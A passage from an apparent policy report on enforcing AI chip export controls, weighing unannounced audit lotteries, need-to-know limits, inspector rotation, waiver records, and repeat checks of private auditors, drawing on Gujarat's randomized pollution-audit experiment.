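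The same method works for a lottery weighted by risk if the agency records each site's weight in the list. Visits that follow a tip-off have to stay outside the draw because the agency cannot schedule them in advance, but the overseer should still see a record of who ordered each visit and why.

The software would cost little, but short-notice travel and keeping auditors on standby would cost more. If travel and standby added a fifth to the cost of a $3,000 visit, 50 visits a year would cost an extra $30,000. A larger obstacle is that some host governments will want notice of visits, and their officials can leak too. The standing agreements suggested earlier would reduce that risk.

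### Limiting what each person knows

The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know about a visit. If each person has a 2 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 6 percent with three people and 33 percent with twenty. The official who books flights needs to know the city but not the site, and the auditors can learn the address on the morning of the visit. Limiting who knows also protects staff from the threats that van Schelven describes, because criminals gain little by threatening someone who doesn't know where the next visit will be.

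Auditors arrive less prepared when the operator gets no warning of a visit. Avellar recommends that the company upload its inventory, a map of its server racks, and the names and credentials of the people who will accompany the inspectors before an inspection. Checking credentials is sensible, since one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. But asking for these documents just before a visit would warn the operator, so the agency can instead require every site to file them regularly. BIS already requires data centres with validated end-user status to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

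Rotating inspectors makes it harder for them to form corrupt relationships with the firms they check. In Toamasina, length of service at the port was the strongest predictor of an inspector's involvement in suspicious pairings, and newcomers were much less likely to take part. This correlation does not show that moving inspectors would have ended the scheme. Rotation also loses local knowledge, which helped the Indian regulator find its worst polluters. BIS has only one officer in Southeast Asia, so it would have to hire more before it could rotate them. A cheaper option is to pair a local officer with a visiting colleague chosen by lot.

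Waivers are another way to protect a violator, and CBP's errors in recording them show how hard it can be to tell afterwards who cancelled a check. An audit agency should record changes to inspectors' assignments as well as waivers. Toamasina's port manager could move a declaration to another inspector, supposedly to cover for absent staff, and did so in 6 percent of cases. His changes made the suspicious pairings more common. GAO reports that CBP also counts "gate outs", cases where cargo picked for enforcement reasons leaves the port without an examination or permission. An audit agency could similarly count flagged sites that nobody visited or waived. Recording each decision would take a few minutes, but someone outside the chain of command has to read the record.

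A recent audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS was not effectively monitoring certain checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong, according to Parisa Salehi, a former inspector general of the Export-Import Bank. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations. The finding is not evidence of corruption, but weak supervision makes corruption harder to notice.

Sending a second team to repeat some audits is the most expensive of these safeguards, but it is the only one that directly tests whether the first team told the truth. The best evidence on repeat audits comes from a system of private auditors.

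### The experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' emissions and report to the environmental regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. That was less than a proper audit usually cost, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

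The regulator regarded the audit reports as unreliable and mostly gave them only a formal review, even though the system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could withdraw certification for false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

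- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

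Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on picking better firms. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest reductions.

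The researchers tested the four parts only as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. A reputation for leniency remains valuable if plants can still choose their auditors, even when someone repeats the readings, and an auditor from the central pool can still take a bribe if nobody repeats them. Two years may also have been too short for plants and auditors to find a way around the new rules.

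### Private auditors for AI chips

As summarised, Grunewald's proposal for private auditors of exported chips has more in common with Gujarat's old system than with the one that worked.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | Grunewald's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, by lot | The importer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The importer |
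| Accreditation | By the regulator | By the regulator | By BIS, which also approves audit plans |
| Repeat checks | Little oversight | 20% of readings | None mentioned |
| Consequence for a bad auditor | Possible loss of certification | The same, plus lower pay in the second year | Penalties for not carrying out the approved plan |

Accreditation and the threat of penalties were not enough in Gujarat. They might work better for chips, because Grunewald's candidates include the Big Four accounting firms and large inspection companies, which have other business to lose in a scandal. But an importer could still prefer whichever accredited firm was least strict. The importer would also know who was coming and could probably guess when.

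Other proposals focus on auditors' personal and financial ties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers audits of AI developers, recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and the firms they audit, and limits on the other services auditors can sell to those firms. These measures are standard in finance and would suit chip auditors too, but the main conflict would remain because the auditor's ordinary fee would still depend on pleasing the client.

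BIS could keep private auditors and change how importers hire them. Importers would pay a fixed fee per chip into a pool, and BIS would assign auditors by lot. A pool would weaken the competition that Grunewald wants to produce cheaper methods, since auditors could no longer win clients by charging less. They could still keep what they saved through better methods if repeat checks confirmed their accuracy. BIS would need staff to run the pool in addition to those who accredit auditors.

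The 20 percent rate of repeat checks would not work as well for AI compute audits. In Gujarat, more than 40 percent of readings broke the limit, so the engineers had plenty of chances to catch a false report. Grunewald proposes 840 visits a year for a million chips. Suppose 20 audit firms split these evenly, with 42 each, and 2 percent of the sites are in violation. A corrupt firm that cleared every violator would write about 0.8 false reports a year. Repeating a random 20 percent of its audits would require about eight extra visits a year and would include a false report only about once in six years.

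It would be better to repeat every clean audit of a high-risk site. With the earlier score, which flags 60 percent of violators and 5 percent of honest sites, each firm would have two or three repeats a year, and a repeat would reach a falsely cleared violator about every two years. BIS should also repeat a few other audits at random, because auditors who knew the score could otherwise safely sell clean reports to low-risk sites. At $3,000 a visit, repeating the high-risk audits across all 20 firms would cost about $150,000 a year, and one random repeat per firm would add $60,000.
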